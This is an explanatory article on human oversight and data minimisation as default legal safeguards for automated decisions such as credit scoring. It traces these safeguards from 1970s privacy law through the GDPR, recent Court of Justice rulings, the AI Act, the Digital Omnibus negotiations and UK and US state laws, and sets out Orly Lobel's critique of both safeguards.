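# Human-in-the-loop and data minimisation as default safeguards for algorithmic decisions, and the case against them

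## What are the two safeguards, and where did they come from?

Automated decision-making uses a computer system to make, or largely determine, a decision about a person. Banks use it to grant or refuse loans, employers to sort job applications, and public agencies to calculate welfare payments. Some systems learn their rules from past cases, while others apply rules that a programmer wrote. Lawmakers in many countries protect the people affected with two standard safeguards. One is human oversight, where a person makes the decision, approves it or can correct it. The other is data minimisation, the rule that personal data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what the purpose requires. Both ideas come from the first wave of privacy law in the 1970s and 1980s.

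### A bank that scores loan applications

Suppose a bank uses a scoring model to decide on personal loans. The applicant states her income, employer, rent and the sum she wants. A credit bureau, a company that keeps records of how people have repaid their debts, supplies her payment history. The bank adds what it knows from her current account. From these inputs the model estimates the probability that she will fall behind on the loan, say 7 per cent.

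Somebody at the bank has chosen a cut-off, perhaps 5 per cent, above which it refuses applicants, so her refusal depends on both that number and the cut-off. An employee could be involved in setting the cut-off, in reviewing the score before the letter goes out, or in handling complaints afterwards. The bank can also choose which data to use. It could easily run the model without her religion, her browsing history or the contacts on her phone, and it might manage without her address. It is much less likely to manage without her payment history.

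### In, on and over the loop

A human in the loop is a person who must make or approve each decision before it takes effect. A human on the loop monitors a running system and steps in to handle exceptions. A human over the loop sets the system's goals and reviews its results in aggregate.

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose a causal test: a person is "in" the loop if no decision can be issued without her, and "on" the loop if decisions are issued by default but she can stop or change them. If the bank's loan officer is off sick, applications wait for her return if she is in the loop, but the decision letters go out anyway if she is on it. An officer is also on the loop if the bank posts every refusal unless she objects within the hour, even though her work may feel much like approving decisions. An influential scale of automation levels treats requiring approval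 and allowing a veto as neighbouring steps, but Baum and Laux object that the human's role changes in kind between them.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) also describes how each arrangement can fail in its own way. A reviewer who must approve everything is prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Under time pressure, she may start rubber-stamping, or formally approving decisions without really examining them. The table applies this scheme to the bank.

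| Arrangement | Who does what at the bank | If that person is absent | Typical failure, after Darapaneni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | An officer signs every refusal | No refusals go out | Automation bias, rubber-stamping |
| On the loop | A supervisor watches the stream of decisions and halts odd ones | Decisions go out unwatched | Fading attention, too many alerts |
| Over the loop | A committee sets the cut-off and reads the quarterly default figures | Decisions go out under the old cut-off | Late discovery of drift and of harm to individuals |

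A bank can mix the three, for instance by having officers sign off large loans and leaving small ones to the model.

"Human oversight" is the usual general term for all of this, though some use it more narrowly. Baum and Laux count periodic audits and preset limits as forms of on-the-loop control. They also hold that AI law requires oversight to be a corrective role, which a person can fill only with real preparation and the capacity to intervene. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) explains that routine approval provides no oversight, even when an officer signs every decision.

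The "loop" in human-in-the-loop comes from control engineering. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, point to early diagrams of remotely operated machines, in which a sensor sends readings to a controller, the controller sends instructions back to a motor, and a human operator sits on an extension of that circuit. They argue that decision systems contain no such circuit and that the phrase is too vague to specify what the human does. Lending partly supports their argument, because a bank learns how the loans it granted turned out but never learns whether the people it refused would have paid.

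The phrase "human in the loop" has also come to mean different things in different fields. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), the human's role is to prevent unintended harm in aviation, to authorise grave actions in the debate over autonomous weapons, and to supply feedback for further training in machine learning. So a bank that advertises a human in the loop might mean someone who catches mistakes, someone who takes responsibility for refusals, or someone who labels old files to train the next version of the model.

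### Three different rights to a human

A "right to a human decision" can likewise mean three things, which *The right to human decision*, a 2026 conference paper, distinguishes. An applicant might have the right to opt out of scoring, so that an officer decides her case from the start. She might instead have a right to human review, which lets her appeal a refusal by the model to a person with the power to reverse it. Or the law might keep machines out of a whole class of decisions, whether or not the people concerned object.

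These differ in whom they help and when. An opt-out helps only people who know that a model is being used and can wait for an officer. Review needs staff only for disputed cases, but it comes after the refusal, when the car or flat may have gone to another buyer. Exclusion protects people who would never have complained, but it also prevents anyone from choosing an automated decision.

The paper lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay among those that have endorsed a right to human decision. But the international lawyer Yuval Shany, in *From digital rights to international human rights* (2023), surveyed laws and treaties and found that they differ on which decisions they cover, how much human involvement they require, and whether the right takes the form of a ban, an opt-out or an appeal.

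### Why minimisation needs a purpose

Data minimisation has no meaning until somebody specifies a purpose, because data can be relevant or excessive only in relation to a purpose. For example, the bank needs the applicant's address to post the contract. The address may or may not help to predict repayment, and it is very useful for selling her home insurance. Nobody can tell whether it is surplus without knowing which of these the bank is doing.

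The rule has no effect if the purpose is vague. If the bank says it collects data "to improve its services", no item is ever surplus. A precise purpose can also let in nearly everything. If the purpose is the most accurate possible forecast of default, any item that slightly improves the forecast counts as needed. The credit bureaus' association ACCIS (2015) came close to this position when it warned that proposals to allow "only the minimum data" could threaten accurate credit checks. ACCIS was defending its members' business, but it pointed to a real difficulty. A regulator has to decide how much accuracy the purpose requires before anyone can say how much data is enough.

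Purpose limitation, the companion rule, forbids a firm that collects personal data for one stated purpose from using them for an incompatible one. The bank may not give its recruitment department the payment history it obtained for a loan decision. Without this rule, minimisation would restrict the bank only when it collects the data.

Purpose limitation also applies to inferred information. Darapaneni and colleagues describe a hypothetical lender whose AI agent reads repayment records and drafts reminders. Although the lender doesn't record gender, the agent infers from names and addresses which customers are probably women, and it proposes action against their accounts more often than against men's at equal risk. Darapaneni and colleagues argue that this inference is unlawful under India's data protection act because the lender never told customers of any such purpose, though they acknowledge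 that the Indian regulator has yet to test this position.

### Three texts and the fears behind them

Early forms of both safeguards appear in one French statute. The Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), which became law in January 1978, opens with the principle that computing must serve every citizen and must not harm human identity, human rights, private life or liberties. Article 2 applied this principle to decisions by barring courts from basing a judgement of someone's behaviour even partly on an automated profile of their personality. Public authorities and private firms could use such a profile, but not as the sole basis for a decision. Article 3 gave everyone the right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them.

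The same statute required operators to declare the purpose of their processing and any links between files, and to get permission to keep data in named form for longer than they had declared. Judging from the wording, the fear was that profiles would replace judgements about people and that linked files would expose private lives. The stricter rule for courts has lasted. When France revised its data protection law in 2018, a National Assembly committee adopted Forteza (2018), *Amendement N° CL104*, which restated the rule in almost the same terms.

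The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy market economies, worried mainly about misuse of stored records. The preface to its *Guidelines on the Protection of Privacy and Transborder Flows of Personal Data* (1980) lists unlawful storage, inaccurate data, and abuse or unauthorised disclosure. Member governments also feared that conflicting national privacy laws would interrupt the flow of data across borders and disrupt banking and insurance. The non-binding guidelines called for limits on collection and for data relevant to their intended use. Firms and agencies were to state their purposes by the time they collected the data, and could use the data for an incompatible purpose only with the person's consent or the authority of law.

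Minimisation itself came in through the explanatory memorandum, which called on lawmakers to end "the indiscriminate collection of personal data" and mentioned, as one possible limit, collecting only the minimum necessary for the specified purpose. Some of the experts doubted whether a relevance requirement belonged in a privacy text. The experts also discussed a general right to reasons for adverse decisions and sympathised with it, but left it out as too broad. The principles do not include a right to a human decision either. The OECD (2013) kept all eight basic principles when it revised the guidelines.

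The human safeguard spread through the European Union. According to *The European Union general data protection regulation* (Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2019), the European Commission feared by 1990 that diverging national laws would hinder the internal market, and it proposed a common directive, which the EU adopted in 1995. Article 15 gave every person the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that evaluated personal aspects such as creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work. The right applied only if the decision had legal effects or significantly affected the person.

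In *Minding the machine*, Bygrave (2000) found two fears in the drafting papers. In 1990 the Commission worried that powerful institutions would judge people by their "data shadow" alone and leave them no influence on the outcome. In 1992 it worried that a machine's result looks so objective that a human decision-maker may give it too much weight, "thus abdicating his own responsibilities". The second worry is a problem for the Commission's remedy of requiring a human, because it relies on the same people the Commission expected to defer to machines. Bygrave's reading of "solely" partly addresses this problem, because a decision still counts as fully automated if someone puts their name to it without actively assessing the machine's result.

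On Bygrave's analysis, Article 15 covered a bank's refusal based on an automated analysis of someone's payment history, but not a cash machine's refusal to pay out from an empty account. The Commission had suggested in 1992 that a bank could grant loans on a score alone if it protected applicants with bad scores, for example by having staff study the case before giving a final answer. The directive let countries either give people a right to exercise, as Norway did, or turn that right into a prohibition, as Belgium did. Bygrave compared the right to a house of cards because it collapsed if any one of its conditions failed. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the directive in 2018, kept both safeguards.

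### What makes a safeguard a default

A default safeguard holds unless someone shows that an exception applies, regardless of the particular system's record. The same default covers a bank whose model has made fewer mistakes than its loan officers for ten years and a bank that installed its model last week. The bank has to find a ground for doing without the protection, rather than the applicant having to prove that the model is bad. The OECD wanted exceptions to its principles to be "as few as possible" and public. Hoofnagle and colleagues similarly describe the GDPR as a law that presumes the use of personal data to be illegal without a sound basis and clearly prefers systems with a human in the loop.

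These defaults can still be relaxed when the risk is low. The European Data Protection Supervisor, or EDPS (2026), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, advises formal and fail-safe oversight where processing is likely to put people's rights at high risk, and accepts lighter arrangements elsewhere. The OECD guidelines of 1980 let countries exempt data that obviously carried no risk. In both texts, the amount of protection depends on what is at stake for the person, and a good track record alone does not remove that protection.

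Critics, especially the legal scholar Orly Lobel, argue that both defaults are becoming unrealistic and are wrong in principle as general rules. They say human reviewers may add their own errors or merely take the blame for the machine's. They also say a bank that collects too little data may judge applicants less accurately and be less able to notice when it is discriminating.

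## What does the law require, and how is it changing?

In the European Union, Article 22 of the GDPR governs automated decisions, and Article 5(1)(c) limits the data they can use. Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, also requires certain systems to be designed so that people can oversee them. Since 2023, the EU's Court of Justice has interpreted the GDPR's rules on automated decisions broadly. The EU's legislators have postponed the AI Act's oversight duties and are now negotiating changes to the GDPR. Britain has rewritten its version of Article 22, and American states are trying other approaches.

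### When may a machine decide alone?

Article 22 carries over the 1995 directive's right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects. A streaming service's film recommendations don't normally have such effects, but the automatic refusal of an online credit application does. The GDPR's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that open an EU law and guide its interpretation, give that refusal as an example. The bank in the earlier example therefore falls under Article 22 if it sends a refusal simply because the model's 7 per cent exceeded the 5 per cent cut-off.

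The bank may still do this if the automated decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the applicant, if national or EU law authorises it, or if the applicant has given explicit consent. A lender would most naturally rely on the contract exception, but necessity can be hard to show. In joint guidelines of 2018, the European data protection authorities advised that a firm can't call automation necessary if a less intrusive method would achieve the same end. A bank with twenty thousand applications a week therefore has a better case than one with twenty, which could have an officer read them.

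If the bank relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a statute, the statute must contain suitable safeguards. The bank may use special-category data, such as data on health, religion or ethnic origin, in the decision only with her explicit consent or on grounds of substantial public interest set out in law.

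Article 22 prohibits fully automated important decisions by default, but where an exception applies, a human only has to review the decision on request. The 2018 guidelines are meant to stop firms from avoiding the article with a token human signature. The person involved must have the authority and competence to change the result and must consider all the relevant data. Bygrave read "solely" in the 1995 directive similarly.

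### How much data is "necessary"?

The 1995 directive required that data be "not excessive", and Article 5(1)(c) of the GDPR tightened this limit to what is "necessary" for the purpose. The article also requires data to be "adequate", so a bank that judged applicants on only a name and a postcode could break the rule by using too little data.

The bank must follow the rule even when it has a legal ground for using data. An applicant who agrees to a credit check hasn't agreed to let the bank collect her browsing history. The bank must be able to prove that it complies, and a regulator can fine it up to 20 million euros or 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

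The Court of Justice has enforced the data minimisation principle in some fairly clear cases. In October 2024 it held that Meta could not use all the personal data it had on someone for targeted advertising without a time limit or any distinction between types of data. In January 2025 it held that SNCF Connect, which sells French rail tickets online, did not need to know whether a customer was "Monsieur" or "Madame" to sell a ticket. It had ruled on related grounds in December 2023 against the German credit bureau SCHUFA, which kept records of people's discharge from debt for three years even though the public insolvency register deleted them after six months.

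Scoring models pose a harder problem because none of these rulings settles how much an extra item of data must improve a forecast before the item counts as necessary. The credit bureaus' association ACCIS exposed this gap in 2015.

### A credit score can be a decision

On the same day in December 2023, the Court decided a second SCHUFA case, which changed the reach of Article 22. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a SCHUFA score. The applicant asked the bureau what data it held and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave the score and a general outline of its method but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

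The Court rejected this argument. It held that the bureau itself makes an automated decision when it calculates the probability that someone will repay, if a third party "draws strongly" on that number to decide whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the questions had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

The Court rejected SCHUFA's reading mainly because it would have left a gap in protection. The bank could not have explained a calculation it had never seen, and the bureau, which could have, would not have been required to because it had supposedly decided nothing. The Court also settled an old dispute by treating Article 22 as a prohibition, so a firm needs an exception before it starts making decisions the article covers, even if no one objects.

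A bureau may struggle to qualify for an exception. It usually has no contract with the people it scores, and the Court expressed serious doubt that the German scoring statute qualified as an authorising law, though it left the question to the referring court.

The ruling also makes it harder for a lender to satisfy Article 22 by placing an employee at the end of the process. If a bank officer signs every letter but nearly always follows the bureau's score, the bureau has in effect already made the decision. The Court gave no percentage at which reliance becomes "strong", so a lender's record of how often its staff depart from the score is likely to matter as evidence. A bank that never measured this would struggle to defend itself.

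### What an explanation has to contain

In February 2025, the Court ruled on what people can find out about such decisions. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated the customer a poor risk. The right of access in Article 15 of the GDPR entitles a person subject to an automated decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The bureau had disclosed little, citing trade secrecy.

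The Court held that the customer had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the bureau had actually applied to the customer's data. The bureau could show how a change in the data would have changed the result. For example, it might tell the loan applicant that with one fewer missed payment, her estimated risk would have dropped from 7 to 4 per cent. A formula would not be enough, because most people can't read one, and neither would an exhaustive account of every computing step.

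If the explanation would expose a trade secret, the firm must hand the material to the regulator or the court, which weighs the firm's interest in secrecy against the applicant's interest in an explanation. National law can't give secrecy automatic priority. This ruling made the right to contest a decision more useful, because an applicant who knows which data counted against her can check whether those data are accurate.

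### Oversight by design in the AI Act

Article 22 of the GDPR applies only when no human took a meaningful part in a decision. Article 14 of the AI Act concerns the tools and information available to a human who does take part. It covers high-risk systems, including those that score creditworthiness, sort job applications or assess claims to public benefits, as well as AI safety components in products such as medical devices.

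The company that develops such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to defer to machines, which the act treats as a foreseeable hazard. The organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Whether even trained people can do all this reliably is a question for experiments.

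The human oversight measures required by Article 14 depend on the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. A person doesn't have to approve each output, and a supervisor who watches a stream of decisions may be enough. The act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can waive this for police and border authorities where it would be disproportionate.

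The act also gives people affected by many high-risk systems a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision. Unlike Article 22, this right can apply even when the decision wasn't fully automated, so it would help an applicant whose file an officer had read.

The bank does not have to meet any of these high-risk duties yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but technical standards were late, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, reached a provisional deal on the AI amendments on 7 May 2026, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). Parliament approved the deal in June, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) presents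 it as a way to support companies while keeping the law's main provisions. The Council approved it at the end of June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and the changes have been in force since July.

The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as lending and recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Most systems already on the market by then will be exempt until their makers significantly change the design.

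The same amendment relaxed a limit on the use of sensitive data. The original act let developers of high-risk systems use special-category data to detect and correct bias, because a bank that doesn't know its applicants' ethnic origin can't easily tell whether its model treats ethnic groups differently. The amended act extends this permission to organisations that use such systems, and to developers and users of other AI. The use must still be strictly necessary. A firm must first establish that synthetic or anonymous data would not be adequate, restrict access to the sensitive data, and delete them once it has corrected the bias.

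### The fight over Article 22

The GDPR part of the Digital Omnibus has progressed less smoothly. In November 2025 the Commission proposed replacing the right in Article 22 not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which firms may make them. The three exceptions would have stayed, but the contract exception would have applied even where a human could have made the decision just as well.

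That addition mattered more than the change of tone. Under the 2018 guidelines, a workable human alternative counts against the claim that automation is necessary, but it would no longer count under the Commission's wording. The bank with twenty applications a week could have automated every decision, leaving the applicant only the right to have a person look at her case afterwards.

Member states resisted, and on 20 February 2026 they received a first compromise draft, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, welcomed the draft in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) because the changes to the structure of Article 22 appeared to have been dropped. In *The Digital Omnibus*, EDRi called Article 22 one of the GDPR's key safeguards against harmful automated decisions and counted its survival as a success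 for critics of the package.

EDRi may have celebrated too early. A later draft of the member states' position, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) of 22 June, restored the language of a right in its recital on Article 22. But the same recital kept the Commission's point that, for contracts, a firm would not be barred from automating a decision just because a human could also take it. If several automated methods worked equally well, the firm would have to choose the least intrusive one, but it would not have to compare them with a decision by a human. A recital can't override an article, but it can influence how a court interprets "necessary", the word on which the contract exception depends.

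The Council agreed its negotiating position (ST 14756/26) on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* lists the position's main changes to the GDPR and mentions none to Article 22. This is only weak evidence that the recital has gone, since news reports rarely mention a sentence in a recital.

Parliament has yet to adopt a position, and talks on a final text can't begin until it does. In June its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report that largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Members have since tabled more than 1,000 amendments, which the privacy group noyb graded in *Ranking* (2026). noyb counted 248 from the centre-right European People's Party that would weaken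 privacy, according to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026).

Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027. The heads of government asked in March 2026 for a deal on every omnibus package by the end of that year, so the GDPR part would miss that target. Until a new law passes, Article 22 applies as it stood in 2018, with the Court's broad reading of "decision".

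### Article 88bis and personal data for AI

The Council changed its position on the use of personal data for AI within six months. The Commission had proposed a new Article 88c that would name "legitimate interest" as a legal ground for using personal data to develop and run AI. Legitimate interest lets a firm use data without consent if it needs the data for a lawful aim and the interests of the people concerned don't outweigh that aim. Member states rejected the article in a draft of 15 April. The Brussels news service Agence Europe reported the rejection under the headline *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*.

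Cyprus, which chaired the Council until the end of June, explained this refusal to the other governments in a note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026). It argued that the proposed safeguards mostly repeated duties already in the GDPR. It also argued that an article about AI would depart from the GDPR's aim of treating all technologies alike, and might prejudge how firms and regulators should weigh the interests in a particular case. Cyprus preferred a recital confirming that AI development can be a legitimate interest "where appropriate". Supporters of reform were unimpressed, and Truth on the Market pointed out that the draft of 21 May had dropped three of the Commission's four main changes to the GDPR.

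Ireland took over the chair in July, and the October position restored the article as Article 88bis. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, the article allows firms to process personal data to develop and operate AI on the ground of legitimate interest. They would still have to weigh that interest against those of the people concerned. Safeguards and the right to object would apply to processing for AI on any legal ground.

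A narrower exception covers special-category data that end up in training material by accident. Developers must not set out to collect such data and must remove any they find. If removal is technically impossible, they must keep the data out of the system's outputs and away from third parties.

In noyb's *AI* (2026), Schrems calls the agreed text "a digital expropriation of Europeans". The group argues that the text would make the use of personal data "in the context of AI" lawful almost automatically, including old chats and posts by people who have never been customers of an AI company. It also argues that the safeguards add nothing because the GDPR already imposes them. It expects large American firms to be the main beneficiaries, since they hold the most data and have the capital to use it.

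The Council's case rests partly on legal certainty. Developers already rely on legitimate interest to train models, and an express rule would settle whether they may. The Irish minister Thomas Byrne, whom White quotes, said the package would "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation". His colleague Helen McEntee promised in The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) that high privacy standards would remain. The June draft added a public-benefit argument: firms weighing the interests should consider whether the processing helps people, for instance by removing bias from a system.

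Under the wording that Cornelißen describes, a firm could still lose the balancing test, so noyb overstates its case when it calls such processing automatically lawful. But its underlying worry is reasonable, and Cyprus had raised much the same concern in June. A court or regulator that finds AI singled out in the text may well start by assuming that the developer's interest is weighty. Cyprus and noyb also agree that the safeguards duplicate existing law, although Cyprus concluded that the article was unnecessary and noyb that it was dangerous.

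The vote is weak evidence of governments' views on this point. Germany, Austria and Estonia opposed the whole position, as Rudl reports, but Germany's main complaints were about trade secrets and cookie banners. noyb counts Germany among the supporters of the AI article.

The June draft left the data minimisation principle in Article 5(1)(c) unchanged. It amended the neighbouring principle of purpose limitation so that firms could reuse data for research or statistics without a separate test of compatibility. A developer with a legitimate interest in training a model would still have to show that it needed the data it used. As with the bank's forecast, this requirement may not limit the developer much in practice, because nearly any text could help if the purpose is a more capable general model.

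Two other changes would narrow the reach of both safeguards. The Council kept the definition of personal data, but a new article covers pseudonymisation, which means replacing names and other identifiers with codes. Coded data would no longer count as personal for an outside recipient who can't identify the people behind them, so minimisation would not apply to that recipient. The Council would also make it easier for firms to refuse unfounded or excessive access requests. Its June draft gave the example of someone who provokes a refusal to claim compensation. The Austrian phone customer had no such motive, but obtained the ruling on explanations through an access request. In future, a firm could try to call a similar request excessive.

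### Britain and three American states

Outside the EU, legislators have split the two safeguards up and recombined them. The table compares their rules as they stand in December 2026.

| Law | Status | Fully automated decisions | What the person can demand | Limit on data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Rules on automated decisions in force since February 2026 | Generally allowed; restricted if they use special-category data | Information, human intervention, a chance to respond and contest | What the purpose requires, as in the GDPR |
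| California privacy regulations | In force since January 2026; duties on automated decisions start in January 2027 | Allowed after notice | An opt-out or, in some cases, an appeal to a human | Reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purpose |
| Maryland Online Data Privacy Act | Applies to processing since April 2026 | Allowed unless the person opts out of the profiling behind them | An opt-out | What the requested product or service requires |
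| Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions | Starts in January 2027 | Allowed after notice | Reasons, correction of data, human review where commercially reasonable | None of its own; a separate privacy law applies |

Britain inherited Article 22 when it left the EU, but it now generally allows the solely automated decisions that the article prohibited. A British bank no longer needs one of the three exceptions to refuse a loan automatically. It can normally rely on any ordinary legal ground for using the data, including its own legitimate interest, as long as the applicant gets the safeguards afterwards. The old prohibition remains, with exceptions, for decisions that use special-category data. The new law defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful.

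California's rules cover significant decisions in areas such as lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare when technology replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. A firm can avoid the rules if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information and has the authority to change the result. Earlier drafts also covered tools that played a large part in a human's decision, but the state's privacy agency removed these from the rules after businesses objected. The final rules therefore exclude the kind of influential score that the Court of Justice had brought under Article 22.

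Under such laws, a human reviewer protects the applicant but also releases the firm from its other duties to her. A firm that wants to avoid notices and opt-outs therefore has a reason to hire someone to look at each case. How well the applicant is protected, in California or in Britain, depends heavily on how the law defines real human involvement.

Most American privacy laws with a minimisation rule limit a company to the data it needs for the purposes it has disclosed, so it can collect more by rewriting its privacy notice. Maryland's law instead limits the company to the data it needs for the product or service the customer requested. Sensitive data must be strictly necessary for that product or service, even if the customer consents to its use, and the company can't sell it at all. A shop that delivers shoes, for example, could hardly justify recording a customer's religion. But the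 law exempts banks covered by federal financial privacy rules, so it would do little to protect someone applying to one of them for a loan.

Colorado had gone further than the others on discrimination. Its 2024 AI Act required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, to assess their systems' impact, and to offer an appeal with human review where technically feasible. The legislature postponed the act from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The new law drops the general duty of care and the impact assessments. It keeps the requirements to give notice and to explain adverse decisions, the right to correct wrong data, and a qualified right to human review.

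### Which default is giving way?

Legislators are mostly loosening the requirement that a human take part before a decision takes effect. Britain has dropped it for most automated decisions, and the European Commission tried to weaken it for contracts. California and Colorado never had a general prohibition on solely automated decisions. All of them keep some role for a human, either as a reviewer afterwards or as the alternative for someone who opts out. The Court of Justice has instead extended the EU's prohibition to influential scores. The EU's member states have so far declined to rewrite Article 22, though their June draft would have helped firms wanting to use the contract exception.

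Data minimisation remains a general principle in the EU and Britain, and Maryland has made it stricter. The EU is adding exceptions and permissions, largely for the benefit of AI developers. By permitting the use of sensitive data to counter bias, the EU accepts part of the critics' argument about discrimination. The main reasons for the other changes are cost, legal certainty and competitiveness.

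The loan applicant's protection now depends largely on where she lives. In Frankfurt, the bank and probably the credit bureau need a legal exception before she can be refused automatically. In London, the bank can refuse her automatically and then bring in a person if she complains.

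## What do the critics claim?

In *The Law of AI for Good* (2023), Orly Lobel, a law professor at the University of San Diego, argues that the two safeguards can hurt the people they are meant to protect. She accepts that automated systems can be inaccurate, biased and intrusive, but says lawmakers look almost only at those risks and rarely ask what people lose when a good system goes unused. Her reasons differ from those of governments that loosen the safeguards, which mostly want to cut costs and help firms compete.

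### Lobel's argument

The argument has four premises:

1. The law makes human decisions and limited data the default, and treats automation and data collection as exceptions.
2. Lawmakers and commentators judge AI against perfection, when they should compare it with how people actually perform.
3. A human at the end of an automated process can add error and bias.
4. Accurate and fair decisions need fuller data, especially about groups that existing records cover badly.

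Lobel concludes that the two defaults "must be complemented with new corollary rights and duties". She wants the law to consider a right to an automated decision and a right to complete and connected datasets, but only under certain conditions, chiefly where the machine is clearly better.

"Complemented" understates some of what Lobel proposes. The two rights could coexist if one loan applicant had a right to an officer's decision and another had a right to the model's. But Lobel also wants the law to keep people out of the loop where they would make the result worse, and for those decisions the new rule would replace the old safeguard. In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) is firmer still, and expects that the law must soon prohibit human intervention in some circumstances. The defaults would therefore remain general rules but have exceptions wherever a machine proved superior.

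The first premise is broadly right about the European Union, though Lobel overstates it. She describes Green's (2022) *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* as a survey of American law that found 41 laws and proposed reforms requiring a human in the loop. The survey actually covers 41 policy documents from around the world, including official guidance, manuals and court rulings, and twenty of them restrict solely automated decisions. Lobel also says data collection under the GDPR rests on the user's agreement, but the regulation lets firms rely on other grounds, such as legitimate interest.

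Lobel bases the third premise on the work of the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, who warn that a system combining human and machine can bring out the worst in both. Their example is a driver whose attention drifts while the car steers itself and who then has to take over at short notice. The premise is only that a human can add error, so it would justify keeping people out of a particular kind of decision only once someone had measured their effect there.

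The fourth premise rests on examples such as clinical trials, which for decades left out many women and members of minorities, so models trained on the results have less data about them. Such examples support collecting records about more people, but they don't show that a bank needs more facts about each applicant, which is what data minimisation mainly restricts. The premise conflicts with data minimisation most directly over sensitive data. Lobel suggests that the best way to prevent discrimination may be to let an algorithm collect and analyse information about gender and race, which a strict minimisation rule could prevent.

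### The double standard and other fallacies

Lobel blames the current defaults on six fallacies, and considers the double standard in the second premise the most important. Suppose that, of every 100 applicants who would have repaid, the bank's model wrongly refuses 4 and its officers wrongly refuse 7. The model's error rate sounds bad on its own, but it is lower than the officers'. Lobel's own example is the self-driving car, which people expect never to crash, when the useful comparison is with human drivers.

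The other five are partly variations on the same complaint:

- People treat AI as fixed, so that one failure condemns the technology. Lobel points to Amazon's recruitment algorithm, which had learned to disadvantage women from the company's past hiring. Critics retell the story often and tend to leave out that Amazon tested the tool for bias and never deployed it.
- They ignore scarcity. Headlines compare a screening algorithm with two highly trained radiologists working together, a service that most patients will never get.
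- They fear the harm from using a tool more than the harm from not using it.
- They debate whether to adopt a technology or ban it, and neglect ways to govern its use.
- They assume that automation and data collection hurt vulnerable people most.

The last of these is more a factual dispute than a fallacy. Lobel says her research found that AI often supports equality, "although of course not always", so settling it means examining particular systems. The point about improvement also has limits, because a later, better model does little for someone the bank has already refused.

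Lobel's main case study is a 2022 report to Congress by the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, on using AI against harmful online content. The agency called the detection tools rudimentary and advised Congress against requiring them by law. Lobel objects that it gave too little attention to the alternative, human moderation. Human moderators also make mistakes, there are too few of them for the volume of material, and the work can damage their mental health.

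The double-standard argument is strong against anyone who rejects a system merely because it errs, but it is harder to apply. The bank can't simply look up the 4 and the 7, since it has no repayment record for the people it refused. It would have to lend to some applicants it would normally turn away, or estimate their behaviour from similar borrowers. There can also be a good reason to hold a machine to a higher standard. Officers make different mistakes, so an applicant misjudged by one may do better with another, while a model used across the whole bank repeats its mistake for every similar applicant.

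Lobel's later essay goes some way towards meeting this point, because it proposes six comparisons between human and machine, of which accuracy is only a part. Applied to the bank, they look like this:

| What to compare | What the bank would need to find out |
|---|---|
| Current performance | Whether the model or the officers predict repayment more accurately and consistently |
| Scale and access | How many applicants each can serve, and how soon |
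| Opacity | Whether officers can explain their refusals any better than the model's makers can explain its score |
| Tracing failures | Whose mistakes are easier to detect and follow back to their source |
| Prospects for improvement | Whether officers or the model will get better with correction |
| Liability | Who answers for a wrongful refusal in each case |

Lobel does not say how to weigh these factors when they conflict. *The Case for Automation Rights*, a short version of her argument, adds a seventh factor, the protection of rights, including equality and privacy. This correction is useful because a model that uses people's browsing history might be more accurate, and without the seventh factor the loss of privacy would barely count in the comparison.

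### Unworkable, or wrong even if it works?

Lobel describes the two safeguards as "becoming increasingly unrealistic and normatively flawed". The phrase combines two charges that need different evidence.

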